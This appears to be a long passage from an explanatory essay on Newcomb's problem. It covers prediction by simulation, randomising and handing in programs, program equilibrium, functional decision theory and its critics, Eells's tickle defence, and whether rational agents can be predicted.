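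Aaronson argues that predicting this choice is "you-complete", because a predictor that is reliable whatever the person does must be able to answer any question about how she would respond to anything. She can base her choice on anything she likes. For example, she might take one box if the name of an obscure childhood friend had an even number of letters, and both boxes if it had an odd number. A predictor that knew her rule would need only the name, but it doesn't know in advance which fact about her will matter. Aaronson sees no practical difference between a predictor that can answer all such questions and a second copy of her.

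This argument is convincing for a predictor that has to be right about everyone, however they decide, but less so for one that only has to be right about most people, because hardly anyone chooses by counting the letters in a name.

### A chooser who may be the copy

If the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the chooser, the simulation goes through the same thoughts as she does, including the thought that it is standing in front of two boxes and trying to decide. Neal and Aaronson separately concluded that the chooser therefore can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal finds it strange that several writers, including Lewis, proposed prediction by simulation without noticing this.

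Her choice has different effects in the two cases. If she is real, it determines which boxes she takes home. If she is simulated, it determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real person's box. Assume for now that she wants the real person to get as much money as possible. The real person's winnings are then:

| | She is real, and the simulation took one box | She is real, and the simulation took both | She is simulated, and the real person will take one box | She is simulated, and the real person will take both |
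|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column. It gains $1,000 in the first two and loses $1,000,000 in the last two. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. The expected causal gain from taking one box instead of both is

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

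The gain is positive when 1,001,000 × s > 1,000, or s > 1/1001. A causal decision theorist who gives at least 0.1% credence to being the simulation should therefore take one box. Neal assumes that the chooser has no evidence either way and sets s at one half, which makes the gain $499,500.

Unlike this calculation, the evidential one depends on the predictor's accuracy, and Neal finds a gain of $999,000 × R. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the causal gain. An evidential theorist treats her own choice as evidence that her counterpart will choose the same way, so she includes the effects of both choices, whereas a causal theorist counts only the effect of her own.

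The threshold of 1/1001 also assumes that there is just one simulation and that it settles what goes in the box. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and follows the majority. The chooser then has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but her choice affects the box only if the other two simulations disagree. If each copy takes one box with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the gain from taking one box is

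(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

If she is certain that all her copies will take one box, then p is 1 and the gain is −$250, so she would do better to take both. Setting the gain to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6000, so p is about 0.99983. The best policy is therefore to choose at random, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. On average, this earns the real person eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal uses the example to show that the copies are separate choosers who can make different choices.

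### Objections to the argument

Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. This follows from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Some philosophers think instead that a simulation could be a "zombie" that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The chooser could then reason that because she is conscious, she must be the real person. Neal thinks prediction by a zombie should be treated like prediction from groups, which means taking both boxes.

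But she would have to be very sure that the simulation is not conscious. Suppose she gives a credence c to its being conscious and, if it is, thinks she is equally likely to be either version. Then s = c/2, and she should take one box if c is above 2/1001, or about 0.2%. Few people who have thought about consciousness can be confident enough to put c below that. A simulation that is not conscious would also run through the same argument, including the step "I am conscious, so I am real", and would end by taking both boxes. So a chooser who relies on this step will almost certainly find the closed box empty, though a causal theorist can accept that, as she does in the standard problem.

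The simulated chooser might also not care about the real person's winnings. The predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she decides. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and who is never sure that she isn't the real person. He doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. This last claim goes too far, because people can have reasons to care about their own futures that don't extend to someone who merely resembles them. But the simulation needs very little sympathy for the argument to work. If s is one half, she has to care only slightly more than a thousandth as much about the money as the real person does.

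A more serious objection is that a predictor doesn't always need to simulate the chooser. A chooser who knows that the predictor uses only group statistics has no reason to think she is simulated, and Neal would still advise her to take both boxes. He thinks very high accuracy, such as 0.9999, requires a simulation because some people's choices may depend on whether they recall a certain memory or whether their pencil breaks. If one participant in ten is like this and the predictor can only guess about them, it will be wrong for about 5% of all participants, even if it predicts everyone else correctly.

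The predictor might try to avoid such people by admitting only participants with long-standing, well-known views. But then someone who has defended one-boxing for 20 years could work out its prediction, like the philosophy student on the quiz show, and even an evidential theorist would advise her to take both boxes.

A chooser may also not know what method the predictor uses. Neal sets this case aside and assumes that she knows about the simulation or has inferred it from the predictor's accuracy. But the threshold is so low that even a slight suspicion can matter. If she is 1% confident that the predictor is running a conscious simulation of her, and thinks that she would then be equally likely to be the simulation or the original, s is 0.5%, five times the threshold. Someone who knows only that the predictor has an almost perfect record, as in Nozick's original story, could easily be that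 suspicious, and if she is a causal theorist, she should then take one box.

Finally, the case may no longer be Newcomb's problem. The standard description requires the chooser to be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and a chooser who may be simulated can't be sure of that. Neal leaves it to the reader whether to count the case as Newcomb's problem. If it doesn't count, he thinks that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. If it does, causal and evidential theorists both recommend taking one box, so the case can't help decide between the two theories. Either way, he argues, the strong intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect is not evidence against causal decision theory.

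This conclusion depends on Neal's premise that only a simulation could be so accurate, which he makes plausible but does not prove. An evidential theorist could stipulate a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time without simulating anyone. That predictor would be a logical device whose method nobody has described. Neal distrusts people's intuitions about a predictor when they have no concrete picture of how it works.

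## Is predicting an agent different from predicting a process it has handed the choice to?

A faithful copy of Nadia is hard to make because it has to include anything that might influence her choice. She would be easier to predict if she let a written rule choose for her, and harder if she let a coin choose. Either way, the predictor has to foresee both that she will hand the choice over and what the rule or coin will select. Handing over the choice can influence what the predictor does only if she does it before the prediction.

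### Leaving the choice to a coin

In a footnote, Nozick adds a rule that the closed box stays empty if the predictor expects the player to randomise. The rule covers coin tosses and policies like "take one box if the next thing I see is blue". The footnote gives no reason, but without the rule the predictor could be right only half the time about a player who tossed a fair coin, because the coin lands after the box is filled. Nozick wanted a predictor that was almost certain to be right.

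The chooser might also profit from the coin. Suppose the predictor fills the box for anyone who is at least as likely to take one box as two. Someone who tosses a fair coin then finds the million every time and collects the extra $1,000 half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. That is $500 more than she would get by taking one box. Nozick's rule leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, so the coin gets her either nothing or $1,000 and pays less than taking one box. The rule also means the predictor never needs to know how a coin will land, only whether she will use one.

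Neal, who rejects the rule, works out a case without it. Everyone uses a randomiser whose result nobody can predict. Half of the choosers set it to take one box with a probability of 0.8, and the other half with a probability of 0.2. The predictor can tell the two kinds of chooser apart perfectly, and predicts the likelier act for each. Out of 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Take one box | Take both | Prediction |
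|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers who set it to 0.8 | 400 | 100 | One box |
| Choosers who set it to 0.2 | 100 | 400 | Both boxes |

The predictor is right about 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.8 for both acts, as the definition of accuracy requires. But it has predicted each person's policy rather than her act. It always identifies which kind of chooser she is, and it has no information about which 100 people in each row will do the less likely thing.

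A chooser who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected one box. Her credence that the prediction is correct is therefore 1 if she takes one box and 0 if she takes both, whereas Neal's condition on her private knowledge requires 0.8 in each case. He considers replacing it with a weaker condition, that her credence should be R before the randomiser gives its result. This holds, since

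0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

But under the weaker condition, the theories no longer conflict. She is sure that the million is there whatever she does, so under EDT, as under CDT, she should ignore the randomiser and take both boxes. If she does so, she never had a policy of 0.8. So the predictor must have foreseen that she would obey the randomiser as well as consult it.

Some ways of randomising are random only to the chooser. In another of Neal's examples, she takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She is unlikely to know the answer until she does the sum, so for her the method is as good as a coin toss. A predictor that knows her rule and her number can do the sum in advance.

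### Filling the box at matching odds

Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from 2005, deals with randomisers differently. If the chooser will take one box with probability p, the predictor puts in the million with the same probability p. Its draw is independent of hers, so there are four possible outcomes:

- With probability p², the box is full and she takes only that box, for $1,000,000.
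- With probability p(1 − p), the box is full and she takes both, for $1,001,000.
- With probability (1 − p)², the box is empty and she takes both, for $1,000.
- With probability p(1 − p), the box is empty and she takes only that box, for nothing.

Her expected winnings are

p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000 = $1,000 + $999,000 × p

The p² terms cancel because she takes the closed box whatever happens. She therefore gets the million with probability p and the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The prediction matches her act with probability p² + (1 − p)².

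| p | Expected winnings | Chance that the prediction matches her act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| 0.8 | $800,200 | 68% |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | 50% |
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% |

Neal notes that EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. An evidential theorist treats her choice of p as evidence of how likely the predictor was to fill the box. A causal theorist takes that likelihood as already fixed, so a lower p gives her a better chance of the extra $1,000.

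At p = 0.5 the predictor is right about her act only half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.5005 for the standard problem. The theories still disagree about whether she should raise p, because the contents of the box depend on her policy. So a predictor can create the conflict by predicting policies well, even if it has no skill in predicting what a person with that policy will do. Aaronson pointed out in the comments that quantum chance in people's choices would therefore not remove the paradox, as long as the predictor knew the probabilities.

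### Handing in a program before the prediction

Boaz, a commenter on Aaronson's post, suggested picturing the chooser as free to pick any circuit to make her decision, but required to give that circuit to the predictor and accept the result. Boaz thought it clear that she should hand over a circuit that takes one box, and Aaronson agreed.

A causal theorist can also agree. Suppose Nadia writes a program that will choose for her, submits it before the predictor fills the box, and cannot withdraw it. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about her, because it runs the program and sees the choice. If the program takes one box, submitting it causes the predictor to put in the million, so CDT recommends submitting it for the same reason that it recommends studying for an exam.

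In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a similar offer, which they trace to earlier work by Yudkowsky and by Burgess. The offer lets a causal theorist bind herself, before the predictor makes its prediction, to taking one box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so she can expect $990,000 if she accepts. If she declines, she knows she will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee this, so she can expect only $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound. Once the box has been filled, the same commitment would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

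Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A predictor can respond to a commitment, but committing not to smoke could not remove the lesion, so a causal theorist would refuse to make that commitment however early it was offered.

The commitment works only if it binds Nadia. If she can cancel her program at the last moment, running it doesn't tell the predictor what she will choose. A causal theorist would hand in a one-boxing program, wait for the predictor to fill the box, then cancel the program and take both boxes. To avoid this, the predictor has to predict whether Nadia will cancel, which means predicting her as well as her program.

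| When she hands in the program | What the predictor has to find out | Best program under CDT | Best program under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, with no way to cancel | What the program does | One box | One box |
| Before the prediction, but she can cancel | Whether she will cancel it | One box, if it might fool the predictor, and then cancel | One box, and leave it alone |
| After the prediction | Which program she will write | Both boxes | One box |

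In the last row, writing a program is just a slower way of choosing. Even a predictor that can run any program perfectly has no program to run when it fills the box. If a person sends a lawyer to the boxes on her behalf, the predictor needs to know both what she will tell the lawyer and whether he will do as he is told.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz, one of the two computer scientists who modelled the robot looking for a can, studied games in which every player hands in a program. The programs can read one another before they act. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use. If both players cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player can hand in the following program:

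*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both get $1,000,000. A player who switches to any other program meets a defector and gets at most $1,000. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, although in the ordinary game defecting is always better. Each player's program causes the other's to cooperate, and a causal theorist can take that into account, so the players don't need to trust each other or reason evidentially.

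Tennenholtz proved that any average payoffs such a game allows can arise in an equilibrium of this kind, as long as each player gets at least as much as she could get if the others tried to keep her payoff as low as possible.

The program above cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it would defect if the other player's text had one extra space. Later versions predict what the other program will do. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%. The rest of the time, it runs the other program with its own text as input and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it until one program cooperates outright, which takes 100 programs on average. Every program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. The element of chance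 ends the chain, whereas two deterministic agents trying to fully simulate each other would never finish.

All of this happens before anybody acts. The programs predict each other well because they have each other's complete text and no player can step in once the programs start running.

### Is every agent already a program?

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an agent must hand in a program to benefit from being predictable. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent's way of deciding is a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and aims and returns an act. She should ask which output of this function would have the best results. On this view, Nadia has always been running a program, and the predictor has a model of it.

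Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. The chooser and the predictor's model of her are supposed to be related in the same way. If she imagines concluding "both boxes", she should also imagine that the model reached the same conclusion and that the box is empty. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents a version of the theory in a philosophy journal, relies on the same notion.

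An FDT agent facing a predictor that is right 99% of the time therefore considers only two scenarios. Either she takes only the closed box and it is 99% likely to be full, or she takes both boxes and it is 99% likely to be empty. So she takes one box, whether she handed in a program yesterday, writes one now or reaches for the box herself, and she doesn't need a binding commitment. She still smokes in the lesion case, because a lesion doesn't contain a model of her reasoning. She also cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Tennenholtz's players get the same result by handing in identical programs, but FDT doesn't require anyone to hand in or read a program.

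If FDT is right, predicting an agent and predicting a process that has the choice are the same task, because an agent is such a process. The timing of the prediction would also make no difference to what the agent should do, because a function gives the same output whenever it is computed.

### Which function does the predictor compute?

To apply the theory, an agent has to know which other things are computing her function. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that there may be no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. The machines' inner workings don't determine whether they compute the same function. If the sign means what it means elsewhere, they compute different functions, but if people in that country use it to mark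 positive numbers, they compute the same function in different notation.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor can be accurate without running anything like the chooser's reasoning. It might know that Scots tend to take one box and English people both, or it might have painted the open box green because it knows green is the chooser's favourite colour. FDT seems to treat such a predictor like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes, even if the predictor is right just as often as one with a detailed model.

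FDT therefore makes the difference between a forecast and a model very important, but it is unclear where to draw the line. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and say that errors in it weaken the dependence without removing it. A statistical model of the kind Neal proposes, with 231 parameters fitted to other people's choices, returns an act for each person, often the right one. It could be computing a poor approximation of Nadia's function, or a different function that usually has the same output.

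We can't answer this question from the predictor's record. To fill the box correctly, the predictor only has to agree with the chooser about one question on one occasion, and countless functions do that. A slip of paper with "one box" written on it would be enough. From the predictor's accuracy, the chooser can infer that the prediction will probably match her act, but under FDT she should act on the reason for the match.

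A related difficulty is that FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if a function returned a different output from the one it does. If the function and its inputs are fixed, that is like considering what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks how other mathematical facts would then have to change. Defenders of FDT reply that CDT has the same problem, since it requires a predictable agent to imagine doing something that her make-up rules out. The post answers that CDT holds fixed only which things depend causally on her act, not the past conditions that determined it, so she never has to imagine those conditions together with an act they rule out.

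In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal and recommended that they revise and resubmit, but the editors rejected it. He considers FDT an underdeveloped sketch and doubts that anyone could spell it out properly. To build an agent that does well for itself among predictors, he would keep ordinary decision theory and change the agent's aims, for example by making it care about other people and its own integrity.

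Schwarz's suggestion changes who is making the choice. Someone who builds an agent before the predictor examines it is choosing a program, and CDT already recommends choosing one that takes one box. She might do this by changing the agent's aims or its decision rule. So a causal theorist and a functional theorist could build agents that behave alike in Newcomb's problem, but they would still disagree about whether the agent reasons correctly when it forgoes the $1,000. Similarly, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as at an impasse and proposes reading FDT as a theory of commitment. That would make FDT compatible with CDT in most cases where an agent can commit in time, but it would give up the claim that timing makes no difference.

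### Changing one's mind after the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2011), tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. An ordinary causal model starts with the act and includes only what the act causes. Spohn adds what he calls a reflexive model, which also represents how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act. In Newcomb's problem these states also cause the prediction. If the agent treats her decision as happening at this earlier stage, then the decision causes both her taking one box and the predictor's filling that box. A causal theorist should then decide on one box, just as she should hand in a one-boxing program.

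Neal takes the view to imply that the chooser had already decided before the prediction, even if she had never heard of the problem. When she thinks about it in front of the boxes, she only finds out what her opinion was all along. Viger and colleagues reach a similar position through their comparison with a golf swing. Neal objects that both views contradict common sense, because people do reconsider an opinion and arrive at a quite different one. His own version of the problem requires the chooser to be free to do this in the ordinary sense of "free", which does not imply that her choice is undetermined.

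A simple predictor shows what reconsidering changes. Suppose it asks 1,000 people for their view before they go in, and predicts that each will act on it. Of the 600 who favour one box, 150 change their minds in front of the boxes. Of the 400 who favour both, 20 do. (These numbers are invented.)

| | End up taking one box | End up taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured one box beforehand | 450 | 150 |
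| Favoured both beforehand | 20 | 380 |

The predictor is right about 450 of the 470 people who take one box, or 96%, but only 380 of the 530 who take both boxes, or 72%. It predicts everyone's earlier opinion perfectly, so its errors are exactly the people who changed their minds.

Spohn could reply that those 170 people were always disposed to change their minds after enough thought, so a better examination would have found their real view. That may be true, but it stretches the meaning of "decided". Someone who would be persuaded by an argument she hasn't yet heard has not decided to act on it. Before she hears it, there are only causes that will lead her to decide. Any choice a predictor can foresee has such causes, including choices people make after hours of honest doubt.

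An agent who may reconsider is harder to predict. Besides her present view or the text of her program, which are enough if she never reconsiders, the predictor needs to know which arguments she will think of and how convincing she will find them. But she reconsiders for reasons and from habit, just as she chooses a dish. A predictor with enough information about her could predict that too, so the two cases differ in how much it has to know.

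Besides taking one box or two herself, she can delegate the choice by tossing a coin, writing a program or sending a lawyer. Predicting which of these she will do takes the same kind of knowledge as predicting how many boxes she will take. Predicting the final choice then depends on what she has delegated it to. A predictor can run a program if it has the code, add up the digits of a phone number if it knows the number, and predict a lawyer as it would any other person, but it cannot foresee the result of a truly random device.

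Skill at one of these tasks therefore does not guarantee skill at the other. A computer scientist who has never met Nadia could read her program and say exactly what it will order, but could not have guessed what she would write. However, no single skill covers predicting coins, programs and lawyers. In all three cases, information about Nadia is no longer enough once she hands over the choice.

For a causal theorist, the more important difference is whether the chooser can still affect the prediction. A predictor with a perfect model of her could fill the box just as accurately as one that had read a program she had irrevocably given the choice to. But she helps to determine what goes into the box when she writes the program, whereas reconsidering in front of the box comes too late to change its contents.

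### Agents that can be copied

Neal briefly considers participants that are artificial intelligences running on ordinary digital computers, so a predictor with access to them can copy them exactly. If the agent deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, such as a video feed, the predictor can copy the environment as well. It could then predict the choice perfectly by running both copies on a faster computer and seeing what the agent chooses before the original has "entered" the room.

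Such an agent can reconsider as often as it likes without making the prediction wrong, because its copy will have reconsidered in the same way at the same point. If it writes a program and lets the program choose, the copy will have written the same program. It can even use an ordinary software random-number generator, because these generators calculate their output from a starting number, and the copy has the same one. For this predictor, predicting the agent's own choice is therefore no different from predicting a process the agent has handed the choice to, as long as everything happens inside the closed environment.

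The difference returns if the agent can use something outside itself. A device that draws random numbers from a physical process would give the original and the copy different numbers, unless the predictor could record them in advance and feed the same ones to both. If the agent could ask a human adviser, the predictor would have to predict a person. Neal's conditions are therefore hard to meet for any agent with a camera or a network connection.

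A predictor can learn what an agent will do by running an exact copy of it, but this doesn't settle what the agent should do. Whoever wrote the agent before the prediction had a causal reason to make it take one box. Like a human chooser, the agent itself deliberates after the predictor has filled the box, but it may also wonder whether it is the copy. Neal doubts that the right decision for such an agent must be the same as for a human. He thinks the answer may depend on whether two computers running the same agent in identical environments produce two conscious beings or only one.

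## Does decision theory assume that agents are fully rational, and what would that do to prediction?

A predictor that has an exact copy of an agent doesn't need the agent to reason well, because the copy makes the same mistakes. A predictor without a copy could use a shortcut if the agent made no mistakes. It could work out what the agent ought to do and predict that. People often say that decision theory assumes such agents, but they may mean any of three things:

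- Decision theorists describe what a rational agent would do.
- They idealise the agent they advise, by supposing that she has coherent beliefs and preferences, knows what they are and calculates without error.
- They suppose that everybody else is rational too.

### Who has to be rational?

Decision theory describes what a rational agent would do, but people can fail to meet that standard. If CDT is correct, someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem is making a mistake, but CDT doesn't imply that nobody will make it. CDT also doesn't require the chooser to have been rational in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that a maximally rational person would have prepared for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. If someone failed to prepare, the theorist can still advise them to take both boxes.

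Theorists idealise agents when they put numbers on beliefs and desires. Suppose Nadia prefers the fish to the risotto, the risotto to the pasta, and the pasta to the fish. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the fish would need a higher utility than itself. Mathematical results called representation theorems show that if a person's preferences avoid such a circle and meet some further conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The probabilities that fit her choices may still differ from her real beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, a man is confused about bets on a coin. He bets as if heads had a probability of 60%, although past tosses have led him to believe that it is 40%. Anyone who tried to predict his bets from his beliefs would often be wrong.

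Some theorists also idealise how the agent thinks. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, ignores the time and effort that deliberation takes because he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories. Newcomb's problem requires much less of the chooser. She only has to see that $1,000 more is better than $1,000 less to follow the argument for two boxes, and that the predictor is accurate enough to make up for the lost $1,000 to follow the argument for one.

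Neither argument depends on whether other people are rational. The usual argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't either, since a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. But in many games a player needs to know what the other player will do. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) gives the example of a simple exchange. Peter can walk away, which leaves him and Mary with 0 each, or he can hand over his goods. Mary can then pay him, so that both get 1, or cheat him, so that she gets 2 and he gets −1. If Peter thinks Mary is rational in the usual sense, he expects her to cheat, so he walks away.

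In a longer game, Peter might also need to know what Mary expects him to do on his next turn. He would then have to believe that she believes he is rational, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. But rationality alone does not produce the standard solution to a game, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Foster and Young explain in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that the usual justification for this equilibrium also requires each player to predict the others' strategies correctly.

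### If every rational chooser reaches the same answer

Full rationality seems to make the predictor's job in Newcomb's problem trivial:

1. For any given options, beliefs and desires, the correct theory of rational choice selects one act.
2. A fully rational agent works out which act that is and performs it.
3. Newcomb's problem gives everyone the same options, the same desire for money and the same relevant beliefs.
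4. All fully rational choosers therefore do the same thing, and a predictor that knows the theory can predict them without examining anybody.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes a similar argument by Douglas Hofstadter from 1983. Hofstadter wrote that any number of ideal thinkers in the same situation must reach the same answer if they rely on reasoning alone. Otherwise, he thought, their conclusions would be a matter of preference, unlike those of arithmetic. If he was right, the predictor could see how many boxes one fully rational person took and predict the same for every other fully rational person in the same situation, without settling the dispute between CDT and EDT.

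The argument doesn't extend to every choice. Two rational diners may order different dishes because they like different food, so Nadia's friend would still have to learn her tastes. If Nadia liked the fish and the risotto equally, no theory would select one of them. In matching pennies, an opponent can work out that the equilibrium strategy is to pick each side with equal odds, but this doesn't help them predict the next pick.

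Neal accepts the argument for Newcomb's problem and concludes that the problem must include people who are not perfectly rational. If everybody took both boxes, a predictor could be right every time without any skill, and nobody could measure its accuracy for one-boxers. Neal therefore requires some participants to take one box and others to take both. He expects much of the predictor's skill to lie in working out which method, rational or not, each participant will use to decide.

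Hofstadter started from the same point and drew a more controversial conclusion, that two ideal reasoners should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Since they must choose alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if both cooperate. He called this way of reasoning superrationality. A causal theorist can accept that they will choose alike but expect both to defect. Each will then correctly predict that the other will defect, and neither could do better by cooperating alone. So people who agree that rational choosers are easy to predict can still disagree about what they will choose.

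### Eells and the smoking lesion

Ellery Eells argued that full rationality also changes what a chooser can learn from her own act. His argument is easiest to follow in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smoking therefore seems to be evidence of cancer, and EDT appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure.

According to the tickle defence, the smoker already has the relevant evidence, like Nozick's son who notices how strongly he is drawn to scholarship. If the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, she can take the craving into account before she decides. Suppose that 1,000 people divide as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

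| | Smokers with the lesion | Smokers without it | Abstainers with the lesion | Abstainers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the craving | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Don't have the craving | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

Overall, 68% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 32% of abstainers. But among people with the craving, 80% of both smokers and abstainers have the lesion, and among people without the craving, 20% of both do. Once a woman knows whether she has the craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her decision to smoke. Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the act from the lesion. EDT, like CDT, then recommends smoking if she would enjoy it.

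Newcomb's problem involves no obvious craving, so Eells looked for something that every rational chooser could notice. He proposed a "metatickle", which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. As Huttegger sets it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some feature of the chooser influences both her choice and the prediction.
2. If she is rational, that feature can lead her to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best on a rational evaluation.
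3. She knows her beliefs and desires, and she accepts step 2.
4. Given what she knows about herself, her act is therefore no further evidence about the prediction.

Let m be her credence that the million is in the box once she has taken her beliefs and desires into account. By step 4, m is the same for both acts, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under EDT, as it is under CDT. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells concluded that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT in general. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, he and Elliott Sober later dropped one of his assumptions about how a common cause relates to its effects, and argued that the defence rests on assumptions about rational deliberation, not about causality.

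Rational choosers are still predictable under this argument. If Eells is right, they all take both boxes, and a predictor that knows this will always be right about them. But a chooser's own choice no longer gives her evidence about the prediction. Neal objects that the problem then no longer meets his conditions. He requires her credence that the prediction is right to equal R whichever choice she makes. That credence is m if she takes one box and 1 − m if she takes both, so both can equal R only if R is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

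### People who differ over the decision rule

The tickle defence also assumes a lot about the agent. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the defence's main premises, including that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. David Lewis and John Pollock replied that some people don't choose this way or don't know themselves so well, and that decision theory should give them good advice too. A forum post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, describes an agent that lacks this self-knowledge. One part of the agent models the world but has no access to the agent's utility function, while another part uses both the model and the utility function to evaluate acts. Such an agent can be attracted to smoking without having any belief about the attraction, so it lacks the evidence the tickle defence depends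 on.

Paul Horwich raised a difficulty that affects Newcomb's problem more directly. A chooser may know exactly what she believes and wants but not how she will reach a decision from them. She may doubt, for example, that she chooses by maximising expected utility. Her act could then be evidence about how she decides, and so about the prediction.

This objection is especially strong because people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem have the same relevant beliefs and desires but differ in their decision rules or their mistakes. A chooser torn between the two arguments doesn't yet know which will persuade her. When she finds out, she also learns something about what the predictor probably detected.

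Some causal theorists explain the predictor's success by supposing that it detects who is rational. On this account, it leaves the box empty for rational people and fills it for everyone else, so two-boxers do badly because the game rewards irrationality. This explains why one-boxers are richer, but it assumes that two-boxing is rational. A one-boxer could describe the same predictor as rewarding rational people. The predictor only has to sort people by the rule they follow, which doesn't require settling which rule is correct.

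Even a chooser who knows that she follows EDT may not reach the result Eells expected. Brian Skyrms showed this with a model of deliberation that Huttegger explains in detail. As the chooser deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will do whatever EDT currently favours. She also learns about herself, so as she becomes certain of either choice, her credence that the million is there if she takes one box and her credence that it is there if she takes both move closer together, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero.

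To see what goes wrong, suppose that the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is her probability of taking two boxes. If she starts undecided, at q = 0.5, the gap is 0.8. EDT favours one box as long as the gap is above 0.001, so q falls. When q reaches about 0.0003, the gap is down to 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If q fell any further, two boxes would look better and q would rise again. She therefore ends up almost sure, but never certain, that she will take one box. She settles on two boxes only if she starts out more than about 99.97% confident of taking them.

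Huttegger objects that Skyrms ties self-knowledge too closely to certainty about the act. In Huttegger's own model, the chooser's act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as she deliberates, whichever choice she is leaning towards. She may lean towards one box at first, but once her act is no longer evidence about the prediction, she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

This repair works for an agent who can learn everything relevant about herself by thinking. As the encyclopedia notes, the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does. Nozick's visitor from another planet, who measures brain states, might well know more. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) also argues that even ideal evidential and causal agents would choose differently in some related problems where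 neither act dominates the other.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

In the trivial case, everyone knows what everyone else wants. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that rational players who lack this knowledge may never learn to predict each other, however long they play. Their example is a version of matching pennies in which the players, A and B, buy each other prizes:

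| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

They play once a day. Each has fixed tastes, but neither knows how much the other likes the prizes or minds paying for them. We assume for now that they care only about that day's result. A good prediction only has to be close to the probability with which the opponent intends to play heads, and does not have to name the opponent's next move.

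Suppose A's prediction leads him to play tails for certain. If B predicts well, she expects tails and plays heads for certain. But if A predicts well too, he expects heads and should play heads. Any other certain choice leads to the same kind of contradiction. So if both players predict well, at least one of them must mix, which means choosing at random with particular odds.

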